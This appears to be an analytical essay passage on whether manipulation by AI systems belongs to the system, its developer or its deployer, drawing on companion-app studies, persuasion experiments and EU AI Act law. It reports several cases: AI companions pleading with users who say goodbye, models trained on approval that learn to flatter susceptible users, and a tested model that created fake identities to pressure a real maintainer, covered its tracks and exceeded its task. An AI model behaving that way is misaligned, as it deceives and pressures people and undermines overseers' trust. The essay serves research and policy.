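If the gym's manager writes one letter and sends it to every member who tries to cancel, we can trace the wording to whoever approved the letter. In versions B and C, nobody approved the message. The assistant waited until late evening, when Dana was likely to feel lonely. If she had replied that she was too busy for the gym, it could have dropped the story about her class and tried something else. *Adaptive timing* means choosing or changing when and how to influence someone in response to their current state. No person could have reviewed all these choices beforehand, because some depended on what Dana did next.

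The lack of review makes it harder to attribute the choices to the manager, but it doesn't by itself make it easier to attribute them to the assistant. Similarly, when a boy throws a handful of gravel at a window, neither he nor the gravel chooses which stone breaks the glass.

Review also seems feasible, at least for messages a system plans in advance. *Proactive AI* (2026), a proposal for dialogue systems that plan future messages, would require these systems to let people inspect pending messages, the reasons for them and decisions to stay silent. Users could also cancel planned contact. If the gym's assistant had logged at six o'clock that it would write to Dana at ten because she would be lonely by then, the manager could have stopped it. Failing to check the log might make him more reckless, but it would not make the plan his.

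Reviewers can't approve each reply in a live conversation without ruining it, so they have to look at how a system tends to respond to different people. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) infers these tendencies for three deployed chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions over the weeks, and in exploratory comparisons it probed less with users who reported more depression, anxiety and loneliness. An audit that scores replies to fixed prompts would miss both patterns.

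### Choosing when to speak

An AI system can start a conversation without choosing when to do so. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) describes an AI that waits until a person has scrolled past about 20 items, a threshold set by its designers, before offering to talk about what the person has been browsing.

Companion chatbots often leave more of the decision to the model. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) read the code of twelve open-source projects, including companions and assistants, for *A Life of Its Own*. They found that the program typically gives the model an opportunity to act, for example by waking it on a timer while the user is away, and the model decides how to use it. In a companion add-on called dylan-heartbeat, the timer goes off after a set period of silence. The model has to produce an explicit "no action" marker to stay quiet, and the program sends anything else straight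 to the user's phone. The companion app Miru tells its model that a long absence may signal coldness, but its program can block a message if the user has recently been active.

In dylan-heartbeat, the developer chose the moment and made speaking the default, while the model chooses what to say and whether to stay silent. The model has more control over timing in Lita, a companion that Ikeda and Ishikawa tested on nine colleagues for about a month (*Where the Evidence Lives*, 2026). Every three minutes, Lita's program had a model draft a message, then used a separate model call to decide whether to send it. Because these chances to speak came so often, the moment depended mostly on the model's judgement rather than on the timer.

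Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions. One woman had once mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion looked up the school's website. She knew she had programmed the wake-up, but said that "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment". She was right to separate the two, since the timer doesn't explain why the companion searched for that school. But her impression that it decided is weak evidence of how the search came about. Feng and colleagues warn that people may see an outcome as the agent's own decision when developers, users and the model produced it together.

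A system can also choose its moment badly. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) tested when models would join a group chat and found that they often spoke too early. A badly timed message can still be the system's choice, but this result is a reason not to assume that a late-night message reflects a good prediction of when someone is vulnerable.

### Answering a goodbye

With companion apps, the user often chooses the moment by saying goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* found farewells in 23% of conversations in one set of records and about 12% in two others. In some of these records, more than half of the longest conversations included one. Julian De Freitas, who co-wrote the paper, describes a farewell in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) as "a voluntary signal that you're about to leave the app", which a company that earns money from engagement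 will be tempted to use.

In the researchers' audit of six apps, a language model played the user and sent goodbyes drawn at random from a list. The researchers used a new account or a fresh conversation each time so that earlier chats wouldn't affect the reply, and two people independently judged whether each reply was manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes |
| --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
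| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five was 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app, and the researchers had expected it to behave differently.

Because the audit covered only replies to goodbyes, it can't show that the apps use guilt trips only at that moment. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people about their romantic relationships with AI companions and found similar pressure at other times. When one participant told his companion that he was tired of studying, it said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it when his life improved. A companion that applies this kind of pressure all the time will also apply it at goodbyes, without having chosen that moment.

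The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. In the first experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received one of six prewritten replies. Those who got a neutral reply stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. Those who got the reply "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. The other four manipulative replies also kept people longer than the neutral one. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but guilt and enjoyment didn't. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in about three quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave.

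In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. In a third, 1,137 people read and rated a short exchange. Replies that pleaded or used physical restraint made them more inclined to give up the app, but "one more thing" did not. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at noticing this tactic.

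The experiments show that what a chatbot says when a user says goodbye can keep people talking. They don't show how much the timing contributes, because no group received the same line at another point in the conversation. The researchers also picked the first replies from those collected in the audit and decided when to show them, so the influence of those replies came from the researchers rather than the chatbot.

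### Designed, learned or imitated

The researchers leave open whether the commercial apps' tactics come from optimisation, developers' prompts or side effects of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The answer matters for deciding who chose the moment.

If a company prompts the companion to give users a reason to stay whenever they say goodbye, the company chose the moment and much of the tactic. Flourish's result suggests that companies can avoid manipulative farewells, but a company that doesn't avoid them didn't necessarily design them. It may never have checked what its characters say when people leave.

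*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research, one of the audited companies, selected replies for engagement. The company trained a second model on signals from users' conversations and used it to reject replies that scored badly. This made conversations up to 70% longer and raised user retention by more than 30%. Such a filter could favour pleading at goodbyes even if nobody at the company had thought about goodbyes. Yet in the audit two years later, Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that used these tactics. Chai may have changed its methods by then, but its low rate is a reason to doubt that rewarding engagement leads directly to guilt trips.

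Imitation of fiction plausibly explains some of the replies. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly selected popular characters, and a reply in which the chatbot grabs the user by the arm reads like a line from a romance novel. Chen and Hiniker describe a companion that threatened to kill itself if a young woman left. A user of the platform had based the companion on a book character with a mental illness. The threat fits that character, so it may have had nothing to do with keeping customers. In that case, the user who created the companion also contributed to what happened to the woman.

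Developers could distinguish these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If the pleading stops when they delete an instruction about goodbyes, the instruction caused it. If it stops only when they give the same character to a model not trained for engagement, it was probably learned from that training. If it continues after both changes, it is most likely imitation.

### Signals the target doesn't know about

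A customer usually knows that a salesman can see them hesitate. *Sensed but Not Told* tested what happens when a chatbot receives signals that people don't know they are giving. Twenty-four participants wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held on a subject such as education or the cost of living.

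Each participant had four conversations with the chatbot, two before learning that it could use these signals and two after. In each pair, the model received the readings in one conversation and not in the other.

Before the disclosure, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the readings and 2.33 when it didn't, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across both halves, participants shifted towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings (53%) and 12 of 46 without them (26%). These counts exclude three conversations in which the participant began with a neutral opinion.

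After the disclosure, the gap in persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance. That might mean that knowing about the sensing protects people, but the disclosure always came halfway through, so its effect can't be separated from the order of the conversations. The smaller gap also concerned only ratings of persuasiveness, and there was no clear sign that the readings moved opinions less after the disclosure. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) gives better evidence on a related question. Disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion, and the model had no information about which participants had seen the disclosure, so it couldn't adjust its arguments in response.

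The sample was small and the researchers tested only one model, which is now old. The instructions matter more for attribution than either of these limits. Whenever the researchers gave the model the readings, they also told it to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt, without mentioning the signals. The other conversations had neither the readings nor these instructions, so the results can't show which of the two made the chatbot more persuasive.

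The researchers had separated the effects of the readings and the instruction in a pilot test. Judges saw replies adapting to a person's emotions in 99.6% of judgements when the model had both, 15.1% with the instruction alone, 2.8% with the readings alone and 7.1% with neither. So there is no sign that the model used the readings unless someone told it to.

Even with the instruction, the model may not have read anyone's emotions correctly. In the main study, 68% of its replies contained a question mark when it had the readings, compared with 92% when it didn't. Participants may have responded partly to this more assertive style, whether or not it suited their emotional state.

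The researchers chose the signals, the side the model argued and the policy of adapting, and they ordered the concealment. The model worked out what state the readings suggested and what to say. That gives it some part in the influence, but a smaller one than the gym's assistant has in version B, where nobody told the assistant to look for signs of vulnerability.

The model's part is no larger because the signals were hidden. Dana can keep her loneliness out of her messages, but she can't control her pupils, so reading them makes it harder for her to protect herself. This may make the influence more manipulative, but it doesn't show whose act it is. A salesman who secretly watches customers' pupils because his boss told him to is no more independent of his boss than one who only listens to what customers say.

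### What a thermostat lacks

Adaptation still seems relevant to attribution because it shows that the system is responding to the person. Ashton's definition of intent requires that an agent can observe or infer the results of its actions. Unlike a posted letter, an assistant that changes its approach when Dana hesitates appears to meet this condition.

A thermostat also adapts, turning on the heating when the room gets cold without anyone approving it each time. We still say that the person who set it to 20 degrees is heating the room. Similarly, if an AI companion follows the rule "when the user says goodbye, plead", the choice to plead belongs to whoever wrote the rule. Adding rules for sad or angry users would make the system more elaborate, but the choices would still belong to the person who wrote them.

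A simple thermostat doesn't respond to whether its heating works, as the earlier case of the rewired heater showed. So we should distinguish adapting to a person's state from adapting to the effect of one's influence on that person. An assistant that mentions the class whenever a member seems lonely is adapting to her state. If it stops because mentioning the class isn't changing her mind, it is adapting to the effect, which is much better evidence that it was trying to influence her.

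Even adapting to people's reactions isn't enough to make a system a manipulator. Suppose the gym's email software learns when each member usually opens messages and sends its reminders then. It responds to results, and nobody reviews its choices, but sending Dana an email when she is likely to read it doesn't manipulate her. Choosing an hour when she is too tired or lonely to think clearly would. Software that had learned only that renewals peak at eleven at night would be a borderline case, because emails sent then might work because people are tired, even though the software predicts only renewals.

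The deciding feature is therefore that the system chooses the moment or tactic because it predicts that this will exploit the person's weakness or distort her judgement, and would choose differently if it predicted otherwise. If no person gave it a rule for making that choice, the choice is the system's own for the purpose of attribution. The system doesn't need to adapt repeatedly. Dana received only one message, and a clerk who planned a single call for the hour when she was loneliest would have manipulated her even if he never adjusted his story.

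Engineers could test why the assistant writes to Dana late in the evening by changing what they tell it. First, they could tell it that she works nights and feels loneliest at noon. If it moves the message to noon, it is responding to her state, as an elaborate thermostat might. Then they could restore her original routine and tell it that lonely members have become more likely to renew when they get a message after a good night's sleep. If it now writes in the morning, it was probably choosing the hour for its effect. If it writes late in the evening whatever they tell it, the hour may be just a habit or a setting.

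## Whether manipulation nobody asked for belongs to the system

In version B, the manager wanted to keep Dana by any means, so he can hardly object to the means the assistant found. In version C, he asked for polite, truthful reminders and the assistant lied anyway. If he isn't the manipulator, then the manipulation belongs to the software company, to the assistant or to nobody. The case for calling the system the manipulator is strongest here, because the manager's wishes don't explain the lie.

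But "nobody asked for it" covers several situations. A language model's manipulation can come from at least four sources:

- **An explicit instruction.** The manager types, "Make her feel guilty about her class."
- **A goal with the means left open.** The manager types, "Persuade her to stay," and the assistant settles on guilt.
- **A training reward.** The manager asks for nothing of the kind, but during training the assistant earned more when members stayed, and guilt kept them.
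- **Imitation of human text.** The assistant learned from sales letters and break-up scenes, in which guilt often comes next.

A manager who orders a guilt trip has chosen the manipulation, whether or not the assistant is a manipulator too, but in the other three cases he hasn't chosen it. These sources can also work together. A goal in the prompt can bring out a habit the model picked up from novels, and a reward can strengthen a habit that began as imitation. So if a model still manipulates people after researchers remove the instruction to do so, the instruction wasn't necessary, but the result doesn't show which other source was responsible.

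### Giving a model only a goal

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues distinguishes between telling a model to manipulate people and giving it a goal without saying how to achieve it. The study had 10,101 participants in the UK (3,590), the US (3,749) and India (2,762). About a third of them talked to Gemini 3 Pro under *explicit steering*, in which the model had a hidden goal, such as turning them against a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Others talked to it under *non-explicit steering*, in which it had a hidden goal but was not told which tactics to use, and the researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The remaining participants read one-sided information cards instead of talking to an AI.

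Some participants considered a public policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, others divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and the rest chose between two invented food supplements. Everyone rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if it moved at least halfway from its starting point to the extreme it already leaned towards, and as flipped if it crossed the midpoint. They then asked people to act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

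These are the percentages of participants who showed each result, calculated from the study's counts:

| Result | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
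| Finance: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: invested a bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

These figures measure *efficacy*, or how far the conversation changed what people thought and did. To measure *propensity*, or how often the model used manipulative tactics, the researchers had another model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one tactic was flagged in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. These rates are rough because the judging model classified 94.8% of clear examples correctly, but its judgments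 matched those of human raters on only 57.3% of a set chosen to include difficult ones. The researchers didn't measure propensity in finance or health because they had validated the judge only on policy conversations.

The 8.8% is the relevant figure for attribution because nobody had told the model to frighten people or make them feel guilty, so the researchers didn't choose those tactics. But they did choose the goal and conceal it, and on some accounts concealment is part of what makes influence manipulative. In the policy conversations under non-explicit steering, participants rated the model 3.70 out of 5 on average for being balanced and objective, although it had been instructed to argue for one side. This condition is therefore closer to version B with a ban on lying than to version C, in which the manager wanted nothing hidden.

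The study also included conversations in which a language model played the participant. In some of these, Gemini was only supposed to help the participant decide, without arguing for a side. It used manipulative tactics in 1.9% of its replies there, compared with 22.3% when it had a persuasive goal and 64.5% when it was told to manipulate. The simulated participants evidently drew out more manipulation than real ones did, so the absolute rates may not mean much. But the gap between 1.9% and 22.3% suggests that a persuasive goal is enough to produce manipulative tactics that nobody requested.

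The model may have used fear and guilt because it expected them to serve its goal, or it may simply have written the way human campaigners do, since they also use fear and guilt to argue for policies. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to tell the model that fear wasn't working and see whether it stopped.

Google DeepMind has described the purpose of this research in two ways. The company's summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), presents it as research into misuse, in which someone prompts a model to manipulate people. Akbulut and colleagues write that they studied risks from "the model acting as the manipulator" rather than from its use as a tool in influence campaigns. The term "misuse" fits explicit steering better than non-explicit steering, since a person can ask a model to argue for a policy without wanting it to scare anybody.

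### Why more manipulation didn't mean more influence

In the policy conversations, explicit steering more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies, yet none of the four results differed significantly between the two AI conditions. In finance, explicit steering strengthened significantly more beliefs but made no clear difference to the other results. The exception was health, where the explicitly steered model did better than the model with only a goal on both measures of belief, and the model with only a goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. The researchers suggest that built-in safeguards on health topics may have made the model less engaging, and participants did find it repetitive. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were written as reviews by other users.

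Results also varied by country. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US.

People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them when the model maligned some group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the user. No individual tactic was significantly associated with what people did afterwards.

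One explanation is that most of the persuasion in both conditions came from ordinary arguments, and the manipulative tactics added little or put people off. The efficacy figures don't distinguish between the two kinds of influence, because they include people who changed their minds for good reasons. Another possibility is that the model used fear and guilt mainly when someone was already resisting. The tactics would then look less effective than they were, just as a medicine looks ineffective if doctors give it only to the sickest patients.

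The first explanation would also affect attribution. If using fear and guilt made success less likely, a model that predicted this and chose its tactics to succeed would have avoided both. Its use of them would look more like a habit copied from campaigners, or the result of a mistaken prediction, than a well-chosen tactic.

### How a reward for approval can teach manipulation

In the DeepMind study, people wrote the goal into the prompt. A system can also acquire a goal during training, and a developer who rewards users' approval can teach it to manipulate them without meaning to:

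1. A user tells a chatbot that she is going to leave her job and sell candles, and asks what it thinks.
2. She presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the answer, and the developer treats a thumbs-up as a reward.
3. Training makes answers like those that earned a thumbs-up more likely.
4. Her thumbs-up records how she felt when she read the answer and not how the candle business turned out. If praise feels better than an accurate warning, the reward favours praise.
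5. Some users respond to flattery and others dislike it. If the chatbot can tell them apart from what they write, it earns most by flattering the first group and being honest with everyone else.

Influencing the user's feelings is one way for the chatbot to get reward, so it has a control incentive over those feelings. It can act on that incentive even if nobody wants it to.

The last step can happen even if very few people are susceptible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all users approve of honest answers 70% of the time. The 2% who are susceptible to flattery approve of it 90% of the time, while the rest approve of it only 20% of the time.

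| What the chatbot does | Susceptible users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest with everyone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Flatters everyone | 90% | 20% | 21.4% |
| Flatters only susceptible users | 90% | 70% | 70.4% |

A developer watching the average would see it rise by less than half a point. In conversations with susceptible users, though, flattery scores 20 points higher than honesty, and training can reinforce that difference once the model recognises those conversations.

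Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme tactics, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with the others. Someone who checks a sample of ordinary conversations may therefore find nothing wrong. The experiments show that training on user feedback can produce this targeting, but not how often it happens in commercial chatbots, since the users were simulated.

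Here the researchers supplied the reward and the vulnerable users, but the models learned whom to target without being told to look for anyone. In the Reddit experiment, by contrast, researchers listed the traits for the profiling model to infer. On the explanatory test, the learned behaviour is manipulative, since it exists partly because it worked on susceptible people. On the middle view, whether the model is also a manipulator depends on whether it would stop flattering a susceptible user after learning that he gives flattery a thumbs-down.

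### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered people and endorsed their doubtful ideas. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its standard evaluations and trials with users looked good.

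Flattery isn't always manipulation, since a chatbot can praise a poem a little too warmly without changing what the poet believes or does. But if it calls a hopeless business plan brilliant and the user then leaves her job, it has given her a faulty belief, which is how the trickery account describes manipulation.

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the model to flatter people, so the company wasn't using it the way the manager in version A used the assistant. OpenAI also withdrew the update. The case for calling the company the manipulator would have been much stronger if it had recognised the flattery and kept the update for the sake of its ratings.

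The case for calling a model a manipulator is also weaker if it flatters nearly everybody, because it may just have acquired a gushing style. Williams and Carroll trained models that flattered or deceived the users on whom it worked and treated the rest properly, which is better evidence that the effect on the user guided what the models wrote.

### When a developer trains for persuasion

A study from October 2026 tested what different stages of training contribute to persuasion. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, started with a small open model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that someone had altered to refuse fewer requests. They trained it in three stages:

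- on web pages promoting conspiracy theories
- on a collection of persuasive arguments
- on pairs of arguments from the same collection, one of which had changed people's minds more than the other

They then had 835 people in the US read texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny. Each person read either a neutral text or texts that a model had tailored to their profile. That model was either GPT-4 or the trained model after one of its three stages. Adding training on persuasive arguments to the conspiracy training increased attitude change by a standardised difference of 0.30. Training on pairs added only 0.03, which could be due to chance. GPT-4's texts did no better than the neutral one. The effects of training also depended on what people thought beforehand.

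This isn't evidence that rewarding people's preferences is harmless. The pairs rewarded arguments for changing minds, not for pleasing the reader, so the result doesn't contradict Williams and Carroll. And because the pairs came from arguments the model had already seen, it may have had little left to learn.

The study is more useful as a contrast with version C. The researchers included the conspiracy training because, without it, the model refused their instruction to "Increase persuasivity". They overcame that resistance, chose the arguments and told the model what they wanted. Persuasive texts needn't be manipulative, and the researchers measured attitude change, not manipulation. But if a developer trained a model on guilt trips in this way, nobody would be surprised when it wrote them, and the developer would have chosen the means as well as the goal.

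### Fake accounts in a security test

In July 2026, a model tried to manipulate a stranger while working on a task that had nothing to do with persuasion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026), the model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the most serious run, it created several fake identities online and used them to press the maintainer of a real software project to approve harmful code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look innocent and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

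AISI's *Incident Report* says that AISI never instructed the model to deceive anyone, but also didn't forbid it to use the open internet or engage in social engineering (getting something by tricking or pressuring people). AISI had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the developer's filters against cyber misuse. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the model to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. The mistake doesn't fully explain this behaviour, because the model also behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

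The invented supporters were a trick, and they also put pressure on the maintainer by making it look as if several people were urging approval. So this was attempted manipulation on both the trickery and pressure accounts.

AISI set a goal and left the means open, but the model played a larger part than in the DeepMind study. The goal in that study was to change someone's mind about a policy, which already includes influencing that person. AISI's task of retrieving data from a simulated network didn't require changing anyone's mind. Mythos 5 turned to influencing a person as a means, and it also chose the person and the method. If a new employee had done the same to solve a puzzle his boss gave him, we would readily say that he tried to manipulate the maintainer.

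There is also some evidence of functional intent. The model covered its tracks after a challenge, which suggests it was responding to how its attempt was going. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a later evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, in which the model went as far as trying to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs. When it didn't go that far, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas several other models mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. A model that drops a plan because it won't work was probably following the plan for its results, though written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why a model acts.

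Anthropic describes a similar case outside testing. A maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Because the pressure was open, this may be closer to coercion than to manipulation.

### What the replays varied

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". If it took the maintainer for a character in the exercise, using the fake accounts would be more like bluffing in a game. Järviniemi and colleagues, who work at AISI, tested this possibility by replaying the incident. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on just before it submitted the code, then let the model continue with simulated responses from the outside world. The edits, up to 16 of them, suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected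 with the test and that the internet was real. In separate replays, they asked the model about the maintainer instead of letting it continue.

After about four edits, the model was more likely than not to answer that going ahead would harm a real person and fell outside its task. But even with all 16 edits, it went ahead in every run they observed. When they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

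These replays varied what the model had read about its target, but not whether fake accounts would work. They measured whether the attack continued, not whether the model manipulated anybody. So they are good evidence that the model didn't merely misunderstand the situation, but they don't directly test why it chose fake accounts.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning". It often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that he was an AI agent because his project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but many human programmers use such files. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They suspect that training had favoured completing tasks, and that training in good conduct may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks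 than to direct questions. They call their evidence for these causes indirect because they didn't have details of Anthropic's training.

AISI had earlier described the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task, and accepted that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic had also investigated a separate incident and found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards saying its targets were simulated.

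The best argument for the instrument view is that a machine can't be reckless and so can't meet Baron's conditions for manipulation. The replays bear on this argument because Mythos 5 could correctly state that its plan would harm a real person, and it carried out the plan anyway. We would call a person who did that reckless or worse.

The comparison is imperfect because the model gave its correct answers when asked, not while it was attacking. Across the models tested, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. A person who would recognise a danger if asked, but doesn't think of it at the time, is usually careless rather than reckless. In the runs where Mythos 5 did raise the possibility of harm and then reasoned its way past it, recklessness is a better description, at least of how it functioned. Someone who thinks recklessness requires the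 capacity to care about other people will still disagree, and replaying the runs can't resolve that disagreement.

### When a learned goal is the developer's product

A defender of the instrument view can give the same answer to all these cases. OpenAI chose to reward thumbs-up ratings, the software company in version C chose to reward retention, and Anthropic's training produced Mythos 5's persistence in finishing its task. On this view, a learned goal is the developer's product, and so is the manipulation that serves it.

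This argument is better than the one that the manager's instruction makes the assistant's lie the manager's own. The front-desk clerk already had a character when the manager gave him his orders, whereas an AI assistant has only the tendencies that came from its developers and their data.

But a tendency can belong to someone even if someone else produced it, like the cruelty that a dictator instilled in Wolf's JoJo. The reply is still partly right, because the dictator wanted a torturer and so shares responsibility for the torture in a way that a merely neglectful guardian would not.

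The reply therefore succeeds when the developer contributed the manipulation as well as the goal it served. A company that trains its assistant to guilt-trip users has chosen manipulation as a means. So has a company that discovers its reward has made the assistant manipulative and keeps the reward because retention is good. Both companies are manipulators, whether or not their assistants are too.

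The reply fails when the system could have reached its goal honestly, the developer neither wanted the manipulation nor knew about it, and the system manipulated someone because of the effect it predicted. The developer may still have been negligent, but "product" then describes where the goal came from, not who decided to lie for it. If Järviniemi and colleagues are right about the cause, Anthropic's contribution to the fake accounts was a strong tendency to complete tasks, which is also much of what makes such a model useful. The model itself chose to act on that tendency by inventing people who would pressure a stranger.

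The reply can become stronger without any change in the system, because developers learn more over time. In 2022, a company that rewarded approval might have been surprised to find its chatbot singling out susceptible users. After Williams and Carroll's experiments and the GPT-4o update, companies know the risk, and one that still rewards approval without checking for it is closer to reckless than unlucky.

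Developers also have a kind of control over their systems that no employer has over a clerk. In the simulated scenarios, Mythos 5.1, a later version, tried to deliver harmful code in 0.3% of runs, compared with 60% for Mythos 5. Part of that drop may have occurred because the newer model was more likely to recognise that its conduct was being tested. Still, if a company can train a system not to manipulate people, that is an excellent reason to require it to. It doesn't follow that the company was the manipulator before. A manager who could have trained a clerk to stop lying to customers is at fault for not doing so, but the clerk was still the one who lied.

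## What the law asks about purpose, effect and the parties

If Dana complained about the late-night message, a court or regulator would ask whether it misled her, what harm it did and who should have prevented it. The court or regulator might never have to decide who manipulated her.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act concerns any AI system that "deploys" subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques with harmful results. The system is the subject of that verb, but the article prohibits placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. PYMNTS's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act* points out that the article doesn't specify who must refrain from these acts. The usual candidates are the provider, which is roughly the developer, and the deployer.

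The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone markets the system, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. They must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she otherwise wouldn't have.
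4. Her behaviour causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the techniques and the distortion, and between the distortion and the harm. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding, because the EU's Court of Justice gives the authoritative interpretation.

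### Techniques, distortion and harm

A subliminal technique might be an image shown too briefly for anyone to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates the voice of a relative. Purposefully manipulative techniques, according to the Commission, "are designed or objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, so an open guilt trip could qualify.

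Authorities normally consider an average member of the targeted group when deciding whether a technique distorts behaviour. The Commission allows them to consider a specific individual instead if the manipulation is closely tailored. This would matter to Dana, because the average gym member might dismiss a message about missing classmates.

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Its significance depends on its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that the ban is unlikely to prevent slow harm, such as when a chatbot reinforces someone's low mood over months of conversations that each seem insignificant. The Commission does count harm that accumulates, such as when a companion app makes its users emotionally dependent. But someone would still have to show that the app's techniques, and not the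 rest of a user's life, had plausibly led to the harm.

### Manipulation that no person intended

The Commission states that the ban covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from rewards for human approval. In such cases, the Commission writes, the system could be deploying the techniques "rather than the provider or the deployer".

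It treats the third condition similarly. The objective of distorting behaviour may be the provider's, the deployer's or the system's own, since the Act's definition of an AI system allows for implicit objectives that nobody programmed. Even without such an objective, the effect is enough. In one of the Commission's examples, a company offers a chatbot to help people live healthily, but the chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and pushes them to exercise without rest or water. The company could break the law even though it never intended this.

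This is close to an influence-centred account, but the provider's conduct still matters. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" doesn't count if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm. The Commission also treats as particularly relevant whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether they tried to prevent it. So a company can break the rule without wanting to manipulate anyone, but a careful company has a good chance of avoiding liability. In practice, this standard is closer to negligence than to intention or strict liability.

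A company facing a fine could object that "purposefully" must refer to somebody's purpose. The words "or the effect" apply to the distortion of behaviour, so a court could hold that the technique itself has to be purposeful even if the distortion doesn't. The Commission avoids this problem by asking what a technique objectively aims at, but the Court of Justice may not agree. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission itself thinks fines this large call for a narrow reading of the bans.

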